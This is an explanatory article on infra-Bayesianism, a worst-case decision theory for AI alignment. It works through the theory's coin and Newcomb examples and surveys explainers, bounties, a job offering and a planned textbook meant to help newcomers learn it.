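# Efforts to Bring Newcomers into Infra-Bayesianism: Explainers, Podcasts and Mentored Fellowships

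## What infra-Bayesianism is and what a newcomer has to learn

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of how an agent can learn and make decisions in a world too complicated for it to model exactly. In standard Bayesian theory, each hypothesis about the world is a single probability distribution. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis is a set of distributions, or a generalization of such a set, and the agent maximizes its worst-case expected reward over that set. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced the theory in a series of online forum posts that started in August 2020 (the 2020 sequence). Other people have since written introductions, set exercises, recorded interviews and run fellowships to help newcomers learn it.

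Kosoy was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, when Filan (2021) interviewed her for the AI safety podcast AXRP. She had worked in software engineering for more than 15 years and on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, for about five. The opening post, *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, appeared under the names Vanessa and Diffractor, which is Appel's online name. Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel typed everything up and filled out the proof sketches. Appel had meant to write a single short post gathering Kosoy's scattered notes on what she then called incomplete models. The details did not work out, but Kosoy found a more general mathematical object that did work, and the project took five months.

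The theory is part of Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which aims to put AI alignment on a mathematical footing. She wants to prove regret bounds, which limit how much reward a learner loses compared with an agent that knew the right hypothesis from the start. Researchers already have many such bounds for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. Nearly all of these bounds assume that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses.

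### Why the Bayesian guarantees fail

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior, which gives each of its hypotheses a probability. As observations come in, hypotheses that predicted them well become more probable and the others less so. If the prior gives the true hypothesis any probability above zero, it has a "grain of truth". The learner's predictions then converge to what actually happens, by a classical theorem on the merging of opinions, as long as the learner keeps to the same policy. There is no such theorem for a prior without a grain of truth. Kosoy and others call this non-realizability, meaning that the true environment is not among the hypotheses the agent can consider.

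In *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, Brittany Gelb, a mathematician who later wrote an introduction to the theory, uses coin flips to illustrate the problem. Her learner assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely. After n flips with h heads, it assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) to heads on the next flip. If the coin does have a fixed bias, this probability converges to that bias. If heads and tails alternate, all of the learner's hypotheses are wrong, but its forecast settles at 1/2, which is as close as the hypotheses allow.

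Then she lets the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 31 flips, at the end of the run of 16 heads, the learner has seen 21 heads and puts the chance of heads at 22/33, or two-thirds. The next 32 flips are all tails, which brings the forecast down to about one-third, and the 64 flips after that are all heads. The forecast never settles, and it stays wrong for longer in each run than in the one before.

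Adding more hypotheses does not solve the problem, because the learner has to compute with every hypothesis it holds, so each must be simpler to compute than the learner itself. The real world is not simpler, since it contains the learner. It also contains other agents who may be modelling the learner, and two agents cannot in general each hold a perfect model of the other. Kosoy told Filan that Bayesian agents hold "a dogmatic belief" that the world has low computational complexity, since every hypothesis to which they give any probability has it.

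A reader of Gelb's post disputed part of this with an example in which a learner has to work out which of two rules someone is using to label graphs (networks of points and lines). One rule gives the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and the other gives the size of the largest group with no two joined. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs in general. But a learner that can choose its own graphs can tell the rules apart with one query, by submitting n points with every pair joined. The label is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. So a hypothesis can be easy to identify even when it is too hard to simulate. The person who replied in the thread accepted the example but called such cases contrived, and added that nobody is likely to find a class of hypotheses that a designer could write down in practice, that a learner could feasibly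 learn, and that includes an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility, not a theorem, but it is hard to fault for an agent acting in the physical world.

### A set of distributions and a worst-case rule

An infra-Bayesian agent describes properties of its environment instead of the whole environment. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits, and the agent suspects that every even-numbered bit is 0 but has no idea about the odd ones. A single probability distribution can't express this, because it has to assign some probability to every pattern of odd bits. The agent instead uses the set of all distributions under which the even bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. This is an example of a credal set, a set of distributions that is closed (it contains its own boundary) and convex (any mixture of two members is also a member). For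 a single event, a credal set is an interval. For example, the agent might put the chance of rain between 0.3 and 0.45 and have no opinion about where in that range it lies. Economists use the term Knightian uncertainty when an agent assigns no single probability in this way.

In her second interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy explained why a Bayesian can't simply average over the set. The average is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits. If those predictions are wrong, the agent may fail to learn the even bits too, even though they follow a simple rule that is among its hypotheses. Bayes' rule scores each hypothesis on all the bits, so one that is wrong about the even bits can score higher by fitting the odd bits slightly less badly.

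With no probabilities inside the set, the agent cannot compute one expected reward for a policy (a complete plan of what to do after each possible history). It computes the lowest expected reward that any member of the set would give, and picks the policy for which this lowest value is highest. For a set C of environments μ and policies π, it solves

max over π of [ min over μ in C of E(reward under π and μ) ].

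In the 2020 sequence, "Murphy" is the imaginary opponent who picks the worst environment in the set. An agent that plans against Murphy is guaranteed at least the worst-case value in expectation if the true environment lies anywhere in the set, even if nobody has described that environment exactly.

Gelb gives an example in which a Bayesian and an infra-Bayesian act differently. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one of two yes-or-no questions to ask. Each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. A bettor wins $1.10 for a right answer, loses $1 for a wrong one, and may decline to bet. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks his answers have no influence on the truth and expects to make five cents a round, so he bets. But he is right about both questions only a quarter of the time. Otherwise Omega can ask one he will get wrong, so his real expectation is 0.25 × 1.10 − 0.75 ×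 1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set covering every way Omega might choose the question. Any bet has a negative worst case in that set, while declining always yields zero, so she declines.

An infra-Bayesian agent holds many credal sets at once, with an ordinary prior over them, and values a policy by the prior-weighted average of its worst cases across those sets. This makes it much less pessimistic than an agent that always expects the worst, as an exchange under the post by Diffractor and Vanessa shows. A reader asked about a gambler at a row of slot machines who also knows that a meteor might come through the ceiling. If the gambler gives 95 percent to the ordinary game and 5 percent to a hypothesis on which anything at all may happen, every action scores equally badly under the second hypothesis, which therefore doesn't affect the choice. The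 reader objected that some actions, such as tearful goodbyes, keep their value even with a meteor on the way. The answer was that full Knightian uncertainty about the meteor would lead to a lot of goodbyes, while a 5 percent weight would lead only to ones that take very little effort, like a call to one's parents. How cautious an infra-Bayesian agent is therefore depends heavily on which sets it starts with and how it weights them.

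### The coin example, and why sets of distributions are not enough

So far a newcomer needs little beyond basic probability. The difficulty comes when the agent has to update on an observation. Diffractor and Vanessa introduce this problem with a small game. The agent sees a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and gets a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin shows tails, no matter what it says. When the coin shows heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

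There are four possible policies, and their expected rewards before the flip are these:

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Always saying "tails" guarantees 0.5, twice what matching the coin guarantees, so that is the plan. (An agent that could randomize would do better still: on seeing heads it could say "tails" three times in four and guarantee 0.625. The sequence leaves such policies out, partly because they presuppose a source of random numbers that the environment can neither read nor tamper with.)

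Now the coin lands heads. The naive way to update a set of distributions is to update each member separately. Both environments gave heads a probability of one half, so both remain in the set. In COPY, "heads" now earns 1 and "tails" earns 0; in REVERSE HEADS, the rewards are reversed. Each answer has a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has any reason to prefer "tails". Before the flip, it preferred to answer "tails" if the coin landed heads, and it has learned nothing since that should change that preference.

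The calculation left out the value on the branch where the coin lands tails. The agent planned to say "tails" there, which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY but only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent adds these amounts back and gives the heads branch its original weight of one half, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, a worst case of 0.25. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, a worst case of 0.5. The agent therefore says "tails", as planned. Decision theorists call this dynamic consistency, meaning that the choice that looks best after an observation is the one that looked best for that case beforehand.

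For Kosoy's purposes, an agent must follow its earlier plan, because a regret bound counts reward from the beginning of learning. An agent that drops its plan halfway loses any guarantee proved for that plan.

Naive updating also discards information about which environment predicted the observation better. If one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, updating each separately leaves them with equal standing in the set. Leaving the distributions unnormalized preserves the difference, because the first then has a total weight of 0.5 and the second 0.01.

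With both repairs, each member of the set becomes a pair (m, b). The first part, m, is a measure, which is like a probability distribution except that its total may differ from 1. The second, b, is the expected reward on the branches that did not occur. Diffractor and Vanessa call such a pair an a-measure, short for affine measure. After heads in the coin game, COPY becomes a pair in which m has total weight 0.5 and b is 0.5. For REVERSE HEADS, m also has total weight 0.5, but b is 0.25. To score an answer, the agent adds b to the answer's expected reward under m for each pair, then takes the smallest result in the set.

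This is why the theory needs something more general than credal sets. A credal set can serve as a starting belief, but according to a comment under *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, the third post of the sequence, updating one generally produces something that is no longer a credal set. Updating an infradistribution does produce another infradistribution, which is a set of these pairs that meets several further conditions. In the formal definition, m may even take negative values, provided b is large enough to offset them. Such pairs are called sa-measures, and they make the proofs cleaner but don't appear in the final results. The short *infra-Bayesianism* entry in nLab, a wiki for mathematicians, describes infradistributions as a generalization of credal sets, which in turn generalize probability distributions.

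Infradistributions have a second definition, which Kosoy told Filan she finds more elegant. A probability distribution can be thought of as a rule that takes a function giving a reward for each outcome and returns the expected reward. This rule is linear, so the value of an average of two reward functions is the average of their values. An infradistribution is a rule that only has to be monotone (higher rewards never give a lower value) and concave (averaging two reward functions never gives less than the average of their values). Taking a minimum over a set produces this concavity. To move between the two definitions, a reader needs a duality theorem from convex analysis.

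Mathematical economists had already worked with sets of distributions and worst-case rules for decades. Kosoy acknowledged in the 2022 interview with Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had published an equivalent update rule in different mathematical language. She credited herself and Appel with the formulation in terms of a-measures and concave functionals, the link to reinforcement learning and its regret bounds, and the application to problems with predictors. When the first interview came out in March 2021, she and Appel had derived some regret bounds for toy settings and still wanted them for more interesting ones.

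### Predictors and physicalism

Newcomb's problem and the "Nirvana trick" come up constantly in writing about the theory. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor Omega offers a choice between taking one closed box and taking that box plus a second one holding $1,000. Omega has put a million dollars in the first box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Kosoy and Appel have the agent consider one environment for each prediction Omega might have made. They stipulate that if the agent ever acts against the prediction, it receives an enormous or infinite reward, called Nirvana. Nirvana is never the worst case, so an agent that plans for the worst case plans as though Omega had predicted correctly, and takes only the first box. The trick works for a large class of such puzzles, though Kosoy told Filan that it fails for a version in which the boxes are transparent and the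 outcome depends on what the agent would do on seeing the money.

Kosoy and Appel published an extension called infra-Bayesian physicalism in late 2021. Its hypotheses describe the whole universe from outside, as a physical theory does, rather than the stream of observations reaching one agent. The agent knows its own source code and looks for where in that universe the code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs the code receives there.

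### What the sequence asks of its readers

A coin game takes a few minutes to follow, but the sequence proves its theorems for agents with infinitely long histories, which requires several university courses' worth of mathematics. The reader needs measure theory to define even a single probability distribution over such histories, and more of it to work with signed measures. Topology provides the notions of closed and compact sets that ensure a worst case exists. The space of signed measures is infinite-dimensional, so the reader also needs functional analysis, and the duality between sets of a-measures and concave functionals belongs to convex analysis. To see what the theorems are for, the reader has to know reinforcement learning theory, including policies, environments, regret and learnability. Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list*, a self-study list for the wider programme,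 puts reinforcement learning theory ahead of decision theory, and both ahead of the infra-Bayesian material.

The new objects come only after this, and they build on one another. The second post, *Basic Inframeasure Theory*, defines a-measures, sa-measures and infradistributions, along with infra-versions of expected value, Bayes' theorem and much else from a first course in probability. The third post opens by stating that the first two are required reading. It replaces sets of environments with "belief functions", which take a policy and return a set of sa-measures over histories, and then classifies belief functions as causal, pseudocausal or acausal. A later collection of further results by Vanessa and Diffractor also lists *Basic Inframeasure Theory* as a mandatory prerequisite.

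In January 2021, adamShimi (2021) published *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, a guide to the sequence written with a lot of help from both founders. It called the posts "really dense" and blamed the complexity of the theory, not a lack of intuition in the writing. adamShimi admitted to going back and forth between twenty Wikipedia pages on measure theory and functional analysis, and still having trouble. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* also points out that if there are only finitely many possible outcomes, say k of them, then a measure is just a list of k non-negative numbers, an a-measure is a list of k + 1, and the whole apparatus reduces to linear algebra and geometry that one can draw. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from handling infinite histories, not from the central idea. A newcomer who wants to understand the idea can put off the harder mathematics, but one who wants to prove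 new theorems about agents with no fixed end date probably cannot.

Diffractor and Vanessa's opening post compares the sequence to a mathematics textbook, in which each new concept rests on the ones before it, and warns that it "cannot be read in a single sitting". They have since added a note that sends newcomers to Gelb's introduction instead. They also offered a group read-through on MIRIxDiscord, an online chat server, where they would answer questions and hoped to find collaborators. At the end of the post, they again invite readers with "the relevant math skills" to message Diffractor privately for the link, and say there is "a lot of shovel-ready work available".

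## Finding out why readers gave up, and paying for a better explanation

In March 2022, nineteen months after the sequence began, a MIRI researcher tried to hire someone to explain the theory again from scratch. Abram Demski, in *[Closed] Job Offering*, wrote that several people he had talked to had "bounced off" the existing posts, and that he was tempted to call this near-universal. Someone on the forum had asked whether the founders' long post on infra-Bayesian physicalism had been overlooked.

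Demski's account of his own reading is better evidence than these conversations. He had worked carefully through the first three posts and gone back to his notes more than once, but he still couldn't confidently apply the ideas in his own research when they seemed relevant. He had good reason to want to apply them. He compared infra-Bayesianism with logical induction, a MIRI method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Both cope with a world that is not among the agent's hypotheses. Logical induction limits how badly an agent predicts, but an agent that predicts well on average can still make one ruinous choice. Infra-Bayesianism can also limit how much the agent loses through bad decisions, which Demski thought mattered much more for safety.

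Some of the readers Demski described had given up early, and a friendlier article might have kept them reading. Demski had continued but still lacked fluency, which usually takes practice. He did not say how many people were in either position.

The job required a good editor who could fully understand the mathematics of the sequence and had good judgement about how to present mathematics. A background in reinforcement learning theory was a bonus. Demski left the details open, but expected the person to write new, more accessible accounts of the theory, help with a textbook and an exercise sheet, and edit or write up further posts. He did not state a salary.

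A day later, in *Infrabayesianism*, Rogers (2022) shared the advertisement with an online community of category theorists, who study mathematical structures and the maps between them. Rogers noticed that it contained little detail about the topic and added a link to the founders' opening post, the text that the job was meant to improve on.

### What readers asked for

The comments under Demski's advertisement support his diagnosis, though people who had no trouble with the theory had less reason to write. One commenter had given up after four posts and, even after rereading them, couldn't say in words what an inframeasure was. The commenter's best guess was that the theory might "put some bayes in your bayes". This commenter had searched for videos on inframeasure theory, found none, and only then realized that the sequence was original research and not an account of an established subject.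 Another reader asked whether beta and gamma distributions, two standard families in statistics, were infradistributions.

Someone replied with a short definition but had forgotten why one can't just update every distribution in a set, citing only "reasons i am forgetting". Kosoy supplied the reason, which is the one the coin game illustrates.

One commenter wanted a self-contained article of 5 to 15 pages that gave the main insights and left some things informal. The existing material was either very informal, like the opening post and the podcast interview, or as long and technical as the sequence itself. The commenter's model was logical induction, where people can grasp the main idea from a short version of the paper or a talk. But the commenter hadn't read the technical parts of infra-Bayesianism and didn't know whether anyone could compress them that far.

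Others preferred examples. The reader who had given up after four posts chose the "cosmic ray problem", in which an agent would take a certain action only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, and so comes to associate the action with being damaged. An explainer could teach this to bright high-school students who know some calculus and statistics, showing them which approaches fail and then how the new mathematics gives the sensible answer. The reader thought this might take a whole sequence of posts. The commenter who wanted the short article was more optimistic and suggested a page of frequently asked questions or a collection of examples, because someone could write these "relatively mechanically". That may be true of examples that illustrate a definition, but showing why the theory is needed takes more work, because the writer also has to understand the alternatives.

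A self-described lay reader asked for an explanation for non-specialists and offered to test it. In another discussion, two readers wanted such different things that one article could hardly have satisfied both. One wanted to know why the theory mattered, with almost no mathematics, and worried that Kosoy and Appel kept making their explanations too complex. The other replied that they already understood why it mattered and just wanted a gentle introduction to the mathematics.

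Someone also suggested that Kosoy or Appel record a talk, since people explain things differently at a whiteboard, and some say better. Kosoy eventually released *Video lectures on the learning theoretic agenda* in October 2024. Another commenter wanted the new hire to have a decent understanding of AI alignment as well, to show people who favour other approaches the value of infra-Bayesianism. This requirement would have made the explanation more useful, but it would also have made it harder to find a suitable applicant.

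### Who would do the work, and for how much

One commenter objected to Demski's plan to find a single person who understood everything, because it delayed every contribution until someone had mastered the entire theory. The commenter argued that teaching is easier to crowdsource than research, and that a wiki would let people improve the existing introductions piece by piece and work readers' feedback into the text.

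Nobody in the thread argued against the wiki, but the theory is not well suited to one. Its definitions build on one another, so a contributor who misunderstands an early one can make everything that follows wrong, and someone who knows the whole theory still has to check the result. LessWrong, the forum that hosts most writing about infra-Bayesianism, has a user-editable page on the theory, but this has evidently not been enough to attract editors. In May 2026, the page still had the text that a user had last edited on 24 March 2022, the day after Demski's advertisement appeared. That text consisted of two sentences from the founders' own summary and a pointer to the 2020 sequence, above an automatic list of posts.

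A reader with a background in mathematics had once been excited about rigorous work on alignment but, like others, had given up on the write-ups. This reader pointed out that it isn't clear to someone who doesn't already know what the theory is about that learning it is worth the time, so the salary could matter a good deal. Elsewhere on the forum, someone who had enjoyed topology and functional analysis as an undergraduate thirty years earlier refused to fill in an application form, but offered to work through the theory for a retainer of perhaps £2,000 a month, which either side could end at any time.

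Another commenter suggested a bounty. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had recently offered prizes for ideas on how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and that seemed to have gone well. Someone objected that prizes suit small, varied proposals better than a long and difficult project. Few people will do months of work for a chance of winning, especially if the decision rests on one judge's taste. As a compromise, a commenter proposed splitting the project into pieces that would take a couple of weeks each, such as applying the theory to a problem and comparing it with existing tools. The organizers could then offer jobs to whoever did well. The commenter guessed that a few tasks of 100 hours each might need $50,000 to $100,000 in prizes.

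### The hire

Demski's advertisement led to a hire. When someone later asked in the thread whether anyone had been hired and whether that person had produced anything, the reply was "Yes", with no name or list of work.

The explainers that followed don't establish what the person hired through Demski's advertisement worked on. *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022) came out that September, and an exercise sheet was among the things Demski had asked for. *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism*, a video series for beginners, followed three weeks later, but its makers credited a summer research fellowship, with Appel as their mentor. A separate advertisement in April 2022 sought a research mathematician, so a new name in the field isn't necessarily the person hired through Demski's. That person may have worked on the exercises, the textbook or unsigned editing, but there is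 no firm basis for choosing among these.

### The game-theory contest

A year later John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, offered a prize. In *$500 Bounty/Contest*, Wentworth (2023) argued that the founders had expressed a familiar idea in needlessly abstract language. An agent that maximizes its worst-case reward is playing a two-player zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the environment. The set of environments is convex because the adversary can choose at random between any two of them, which makes every mixture of the two available to it as well.

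In the coin game, if Murphy picks COPY and REVERSE HEADS with probability one half each, the agent earns 0.625 on average by always saying "tails" or by matching the coin, and 0.375 with either of the other two policies. So 0.625 is the most the agent can expect against this mixture, and it can guarantee that average by randomizing. Game theorists call this number the value of the game.

The agent in the 2020 sequence does not randomize, however, and can guarantee only 0.5. The order of moves matters for that agent, so a faithful translation has to specify that Murphy sees the policy before choosing the environment. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy rely on this order in the Nirvana trick, because it lets the agent's choice of policy affect which environment it ends up in. A commenter under Wentworth's announcement recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic view basically works and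 that she had a result somewhere about the equivalence.

Wentworth wanted an intuitive explainer that covered as many of the major definitions and results as possible. He wanted it to state each result in game-theoretic terms, explain what it meant, and perhaps mention whether game theorists already had a theorem that served the same purpose. He didn't care about the measure theory. An entry could also win money by showing where infra-Bayesianism differs from a zero-sum game and what follows from the difference.

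Wentworth made the bounty a contest because he feared that someone would write the wrong thing in good faith and expect payment. Entrants had to publish their explanation on LessWrong by the end of April 2023 and message him, and he would divide the money by his own "highly-subjective judgement". He also counted his own three-paragraph sketch as an entry, so if nobody improved on it he would pay nothing. He admitted that $500 probably wouldn't cover the effort and invited others to contribute. Four people added $200, $500, $200 and $80, bringing the total to $1,480. Someone who had looked closely at the theory then told one donor that it might not be very insightful. The donor left the money in but now expected to learn that infra-Bayesianism amounts to game theory.

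No entry did exactly what Wentworth had asked. He gave 75 percent of the money, or $1,110, to David Matolcsi for *A very non-technical explanation of the basics of infra-Bayesianism*, posted four days before the deadline. Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen and felt he now had a decent intuitive idea of what the theory does. But it contained no mathematics, so it did not provide the translation he had wanted between the concepts and the founders' definitions.

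The prize was cheap partly because Matolcsi already knew the subject. He had posted a long critical review of infra-Bayesianism and a companion piece on its performance guarantees on 28 February, almost a month before the contest opened. A newcomer would have had to learn the theory first. *Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* took about 400 hours of combined study before work on its videos began. The entire $1,480 pot would have paid less than four dollars an hour for that study, and nothing for the writing. A small prize is unlikely to pay for anyone to learn a theory, though it can persuade someone who already understands it to write about it.

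In August 2023, three months after the contest deadline, a user called Lorxus posted *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, an explainer with a link to the contest. It took the opposite approach to Matolcsi's, with about 12,000 words and a lot of mathematics. In the comments, a reader complained about unstated assumptions and piles of abstractions.

### The textbook

The most ambitious plan was a "living textbook" that would explain everything from scratch and change as new results came in. In a review of the opening post, Appel described working on it. Appel, who posts as Diffractor and writes with Vanessa Kosoy, now felt able to explain the ideas in many of the later posts better than the posts had. The Nirvana trick, for instance, had gone from a "weird hack that happens to work" to something that follows directly from a more elegant version of the mathematics.

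Someone putting together a curriculum asked whether the textbook was public yet. Appel instead offered exercises, describing them as effectively the book's exercise section. Demski's advertisement listed helping with a textbook as a probable duty. In another discussion, Kosoy said Appel was working on a textbook, which might help. The reader who worried about overly complex explanations replied by asking whether Appel was testing different explanations on people with different backgrounds.

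No version of the textbook seems to have been published. LessWrong's list of posts on infra-Bayesianism contained none as of May 2026, although a draft may circulate privately. The founders' advice to newcomers is stronger evidence. Their note refers readers to Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* and warns that the sequence "uses obsolete notation and is not optimized for pedagogy". If they had a public textbook of their own, that note would have been the obvious place to link to it.

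The most likely reason for the delay is that the theory kept changing. In the thread under Demski's advertisement, Kosoy said it wasn't clear which kinds of infradistribution the theory needed. Her work on physicalism favoured one class, while her early work on learning algorithms suggested another, narrower even than credal sets. She also doubted that a good update rule was strictly necessary, and thought good learning algorithms seemed more important in practice. A-measures exist largely to make updating work and are among the hardest things in the sequence for a beginner, so a textbook author would have had to decide how much space to give them. Explainers had the same problem. In the discussion of *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, someone replying to the reader who wanted fewer abstractions questioned whether a rewrite still made sense now that the foundations had "changed a bunch", and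 offered a quick account of the motivation instead.

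## Writing an introduction: what each explainer kept and left out

One reviewer of Diffractor and Vanessa's opening post called the sequence a favourite among that year's work on the theory of ideal agents, "without actually understanding it", and looked forward to other people digesting it. At least six people have since tried to explain it in writing, and each had to decide how much of the theory to leave out.

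The worst-case rule is the easiest part to explain because it needs only sets of ordinary probability distributions. The update rule is harder because it needs a-measures, and the theorems about learning are hardest because they involve infinite histories.

### Guides that keep the mathematics

adamShimi wrote *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* for people who meant to go on to the sequence itself. They could read it quickly for the general idea, or spend between two hours and a whole afternoon on it and come away with a detailed map. It covers the reasons for the theory, the definition of an infradistribution and one route from there to problems like Newcomb's. It leaves out most of the proofs and the founders' more advanced post on the same mathematics.

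The most useful part is a walk through the conditions that a set of pairs (m, b) must meet to count as an infradistribution, when there are only finitely many outcomes. The set gives a reward function f the value

min over (m, b) of [ Σ m(x) f(x) + b ],

where the sum runs over the outcomes x. Several of the conditions turn out to be housekeeping. The set has to contain its limit points, every mixture of its members, and everything one can get by adding an sa-measure to a member. None of these additions can lower the minimum. If one pair scores 0.3 and another 0.7, for example, any mixture of the two scores somewhere in between. Two sets that differ only in such additions lead to the same decisions, so the theory treats them as one. A further condition fixes the scale, so that a reward of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a reward of 1 everywhere is worth 1. For one technical condition, which confines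 the minimal members to a compact set, adamShimi admitted not knowing exactly where it matters and asked readers to accept it.

adamShimi also filled a gap in the sequence, whose third post never states outright that a well-behaved belief function returns infradistributions. But the guide contains a slip of its own. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, an agent that takes one box when it sees the money should find the box full, and an agent that always takes both should find it empty. The guide has these the wrong way round. The argument survives the correction, though a beginner checking it by hand could easily get stuck there.

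*Untangling Infrabayesianism*, a 28-page PDF by Lorxus, requires some simple decision theory, the basics of topology and linear algebra, and enough measure theory to know how a Lebesgue integral works. Readers don't need to learn the founders' notation, because Lorxus replaced it and added a dictionary between the two notations at the end. Lorxus told readers that not having studied the original closely was an advantage.

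One reader who knew linear algebra, but no measure theory and very little topology, asked whether all the heavy mathematics was necessary. The reader guessed that the theory works by keeping a convex set of distributions, discarding any that the evidence rules out, and choosing the action with the best worst-case expected value over the rest. The reader suspected that this was wrong but couldn't tell why. The guess lacks the two corrections that the coin game requires, the unnormalized weights and the reward on other branches. The reader had worked out the worst-case rule independently and was missing only the update rule, but no one who replied explained that.

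Much of the discussion was instead about one of the prerequisites. Lorxus expected readers to know why nobody can sensibly assign a measure to every subset of a line, and someone asked why. The person who answered divided the interval from 0 to 1 into groups of points that differ by rational numbers, which gives uncountably many groups, each of them countable. They then argued that if every group had measure zero, the whole interval would too. This does not follow, because measures add up only over countably many sets. The standard proof picks one point from each group and shifts the resulting collection by every rational number, which gives countably many copies. When a reader questioned the counting, the person who had answered admitted they had probably mixed up two proofs. A prerequisite that people explaining the theory can get wrong is harder than "a little measure theory" suggests.

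*An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2023), posted a month after Lorxus's explainer, is pitched at roughly the level of a high-school probability class. It has simple exercises with answers at the back, because the writer finds that these help in learning to do computations. It was posted "80%-baked", with the answer sheet unfinished. A commenter on *Untangling Infrabayesianism* recommends it as a companion for people with less mathematics. Nobody has commented on the introduction itself, so it is hard to tell whether anyone has worked through the exercises.

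### Keeping the decision rule

Thomas Larsen published a gentler explainer in May 2022 for people who did not want to start with the mathematics. Readers need to know what an expected value is and be comfortable with a little set notation. His first example is a world made of two bits. An agent gives some probability to the worlds (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0) but none to (1, 1), which is the true one. When it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0, and it cannot correct the mistake by reasoning within its hypotheses.

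Most of the explainer is about decisions, and Larsen's most detailed example is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Box A holds $1. Omega has put $100 in box B only if it predicted that the agent would take B alone on seeing it full. A policy specifies what the agent does when B is full and when B is empty, so there are four policies. Larsen sets up one environment for each policy that Omega might have predicted and applies the Nirvana trick with an infinite reward. Each column in the table is a policy that Omega predicted.

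| Agent's policy | Always B alone | B alone only if full | B alone only if empty | Always both | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B alone | 100 | 100 | 0 | Nirvana | 0 |
| B alone only if full | 100 | 100 | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |
| B alone only if empty | Nirvana | Nirvana | 0 | Nirvana | 0 |
| Always both | Nirvana | Nirvana | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

The agent that always takes both boxes and the one that takes B alone only if it is full both have a worst case of $1, so the worst-case rule can't rank one above the other. Omega would actually leave the first with $1 and the second with $100. The Nirvana trick punishes Murphy for a wrong prediction only if the agent's behaviour exposes it, and an agent facing an empty box never shows what it would have done with a full one. Kosoy and Appel call a problem pseudocausal if nothing in it depends on what the agent would do in a situation that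 has no chance of arising, and the transparent version with a perfect predictor doesn't meet this condition.

Larsen fixes this by letting Omega make mistakes, say by getting the box wrong one time in a hundred. Both situations can now arise, so any mismatch between the policy and the prediction gives some chance of Nirvana, which makes the expected reward infinite. Murphy therefore has to predict correctly. Taking B alone only if it is full is then worth 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 1, or $99.01, and always taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 101, or $2.

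A reader who redoes these sums will find a couple of errors in the text. Larsen writes that both policies of taking one box when B is empty guarantee $100, but an agent that also takes both boxes when B is full would get nothing. He also swaps the known and unknown bits in a passage on the two-bit world.

His other simplification matters more. He calls any convex set of probability distributions an infradistribution, which leaves out the weights and the reward on other branches, and with them the update rule. One of the first questions in the comments was about this omission. Evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news, and a reader couldn't see how the infra-Bayesian agent differed from one that followed this theory and ruled out wrong predictions by Omega. Larsen agreed that the two behave identically in Newcomb's problem, and he needed another puzzle, counterfactual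 mugging, to separate them. In this puzzle, Omega tosses a coin and asks for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, Omega pays a large sum, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. An evidential agent that has seen tails refuses, because paying now only loses money. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the reward on the heads branch, so it pays. Someone who has read only the explainer could not have worked this out, because the difference depends on how the agent updates after an observation.

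The same reader asked where the set of environments comes from. If it contains every possible environment, the agent should behave as though it lived in the worst possible world. Larsen replied that in a puzzle like Newcomb's, whoever sets up the problem writes the set by hand, with one environment per policy, while a learning agent has many sets and a prior over them. He also reassured the reader, who had worried about missing something obvious, that the general framework was "genuinely very complicated" and said he had wanted to motivate the basic ideas first.

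Another commenter disputed Larsen's argument that an agent inside the world can't model the world because it would have to contain a complete model of itself. A complete self-description is possible in some cases, since programs called quines print their own source code and compression can make a description much smaller than the thing it describes. Larsen's other argument, about computing time, is stronger. An agent may be able to store a description of itself, but it can't in general finish running that description as one step in a decision before it has made the decision.

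### Keeping the guarantee

David Matolcsi, whose contest entry won most of Wentworth's prize money in 2023, wrote for people with no mathematical background. He concentrated on what a learner can be sure of achieving when all of its hypotheses are wrong. He left out a-measures and the update rule, and covered Newcomb's problem briefly, warning that it wasn't his area. The entry abridges his longer post on performance guarantees, which has more examples and more careful definitions but still requires little preparation.

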